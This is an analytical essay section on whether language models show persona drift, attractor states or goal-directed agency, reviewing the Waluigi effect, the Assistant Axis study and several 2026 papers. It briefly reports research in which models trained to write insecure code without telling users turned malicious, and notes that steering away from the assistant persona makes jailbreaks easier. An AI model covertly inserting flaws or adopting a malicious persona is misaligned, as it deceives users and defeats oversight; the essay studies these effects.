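Asking a model about its inner state does not avoid these problems. The forum post *Mapping LLM attractor states* describes giving DeepSeek v3 a thousand long conversations and asking which part of each one felt "most alive". The answers formed five clusters, which the post tentatively calls attractors. A commenter suggested repeating the test with a very different question, because the clusters might reflect the wording of the original one. They also reflect the input, since about a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic and one of the clusters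 was "sensual / embodied".

### The Waluigi effect and persona drift

In March 2023 Cleo Nardo made a related claim in *The Waluigi Effect*, named after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's video games. Nardo argued that training a model to have a desirable trait makes it easier to bring out the opposite trait, for three reasons. Texts that state a rule often describe people breaking it. Once a description has singled out a character, specifying its opposite takes little more information. And stories often pair a hero with a villain.

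Nardo also conjectured that these opposite characters are attractor states. A villain can pretend to be helpful, so a helpful reply is compatible with both characters. But a truly helpful character would never behave like a villain, so a single bad reply permanently rules it out.

The asymmetry alone does not make the villain an attractor. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to its text coming from a sincere helper and 1% to its coming from a villain pretending to be one, and the villain misbehaves in 5% of its replies. One bad reply raises the villain's probability to 100%. But each good reply multiplies the villain's odds by 0.95, so 100 good replies lower them from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 17,000. If the model produces replies in line with these probabilities, only 1% of conversations ever turn bad, though those that do never return to the sincere helper.

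This is different if characters can change. If a sincere character has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning bad in each reply and never reforms, 63% of conversations will have turned bad after 1,000 replies. Nardo's conjecture therefore holds only if characters turn bad more readily than they reform, and only experiments on real models can show whether they do.

Some later findings fit the claim that an opposite character is easy to bring out. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers at OpenAI traced a similar effect to a "toxic persona" direction in the hidden states. They also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour, so the models were not stuck in the bad persona. These experiments changed the weights,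 whereas Nardo's conjecture is about what happens within a conversation.

The most relevant study of drift within conversations is *The Assistant Axis*, which Christina Lu and colleagues published in January 2026. They recorded hidden states while models played many characters. These states varied most along a direction running from the usual helpful assistant to characters unlike it. According to Vasilenko's summary of the study, steering along this axis affects how stable the persona is and how easily jailbreaks succeed. Models tended to drift away from the assistant end in conversations about their own nature or with emotionally vulnerable users.

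These results support the claim that personas drift, but not the claim that they drift towards an evil twin. Models steered far from the assistant end often adopted a mystical, theatrical style, which is closer to the blissful conversations than to a villain. The user's latest message also predicted well where the next reply would fall on the axis, which suggests that the current text matters more than a pull towards any particular persona. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely to the assistant persona. They could stabilize that persona by keeping the hidden states within a fixed range along the axis, but this stability comes from an external controller rather than from the model itself.

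Apparent drift can also come from the way researchers measure it. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) studied an agent called Ada by sampling its answers to a fixed set of questions. After a long stretch of one repeated bureaucratic passage, the distributions of answers to different questions moved closer together, which looked like a fading identity. With varied filler text, Tanner found no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens. The result needs independent replication, since Tanner was the only person who rated the quality of the answers and Ada contributed to the research. It also shows persistence rather than recovery from a disturbance, and Ada receives a document describing its identity in every session.

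### Traits that are present together

An agent that describes itself consistently may not act accordingly. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) explains how. Suppose an agent has a name, a role and a rule to protect privacy. When a tester asks about each in turn, the surrounding program retrieves the relevant note, and the agent answers correctly. But when the agent has to choose an action, the note about privacy may be missing from its context.

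Perrier and Bennett distinguish two conditions that a window of time can meet. "Occurrence" requires each trait to be active at some step in the window, while "co-instantiation" requires all the traits to be active at the same step. They define a persistence score for each condition as the share of windows that meet it.

The two scores can differ widely. Suppose each of three traits is active at half of all steps, independently of the others. In a window of six steps, there is a 95% chance that each trait is active at least once, but only a 55% chance that all three are active at the same step. The chance that all three are active at the particular step when the agent acts is 12.5%, so even the stricter score can overstate how much the traits govern an action.

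Both scores measure what the surrounding program makes available. They count a trait as active if the relevant text, document or setting is in place, whether or not the model uses it. A disposition that exists only in the weights would not affect either score, even if it shaped every reply. Perrier and Bennett report no measurements on real agents.

They also define a recovery score, essentially 1 − d₁/d₀, where d₀ is the distance between the drifted state and the intended identity, and d₁ is the distance remaining after corrective interventions. If an agent loses three of its four traits and the interventions restore two, the score is 0.67. This measures how well someone else can repair the agent's identity. To support the argument for agency, the agent would have to recover without such help.

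### Measures from consciousness research

In *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, Ugail and Howard (2026) analyzed GPT-2 medium with two measures that neuroscientists use to distinguish waking brains from unconscious ones. They let the model generate 256 tokens at a time and recorded 128 coordinates of the newest token's hidden states. One measure, the Hurst exponent, describes how long fluctuations in a signal persist. They gave the highest score to an exponent of 0.7, a typical value for a waking brain. The other measure is how much the synchronization between coordinates varies over time. Neuroscientists call this metastability, though the word can also refer to a long-lasting state that a system eventually leaves.

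An index combining the two was highest for prompts that asked for reasoning (0.41), lower for the same prompts at a very high temperature (−0.19), and lowest for prompts that asked the model to repeat a word or phrase (−0.58). With 15 runs per condition, the difference between reasoning and high temperature was statistically significant, but the difference between reasoning and repetition was not after correction for multiple comparisons. However, the published figures are inconsistent, since the means and standard errors imply a t-value of about 7.9 for the comparison with repetition, but the reported value is 2.48.

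The index may also reflect the text more than the organization of the model. Repeated words give the network repeated inputs, so its hidden states will fluctuate differently however the model is organized. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that their conditions also differ in vocabulary and randomness. As with recurrence plots, a useful control would be to run the model on explanations and lists of repeated words written by humans.

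Ugail and Howard stress that the index does not measure consciousness. It also provides no evidence about agency, since a difference between two kinds of text generation does not show that the model has a goal or returns to one.

### Recovery by new means

Better evidence for agency would come from a model that recovers by new means, in new settings, and without a textual cue. Suppose a model that manages files seems to have a goal of its own, such as keeping backups. An experimenter could remove the usual backup program and see whether the model finds another way to copy the files. The experimenter could then give it a very different job, such as running a calendar, and see whether it protects those records too. Finally, as in the test for a gloomy mood, the experimenter could delete every mention of backups from the context, recompute the cache, and check whether the behaviour persists.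 The experiment would also need a comparison model with the same skills but different training, since copying files may simply be good practice.

The last step matters because text can produce much of the goal-directed behavior. When Llama-3.3-70B returned to its topic under steering, the off-topic text was enough to trigger a restart. Still, if a model lost its goal when the text stating it was removed, that would not rule out agency altogether. A person with a poor memory can pursue a plan with the help of a notebook. If the system includes the context, as Flint's approach allows, then the model and its instructions together may pursue a goal that the model would not pursue alone, but that goal would belong to the combined system rather than to the model itself.

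Ordinary work with tools provides better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than the end states of conversations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model delegated part of a task to a helper model, which returned wrong information. Claude Mythos Preview noticed the error, worked out why it had happened, and fixed the cause instead of just trying again. In another case, it set up a system in an unfamiliar environment and dealt with each error by examining other environments and reading the documentation. In both cases, the model recovered from errors by finding a new approach. These are anecdotes from Anthropic's own testing, and the goals came from the people who assigned the tasks. When the same model had no task and only a copy of itself to talk to, it usually ended up repeating itself about how to end the conversation.
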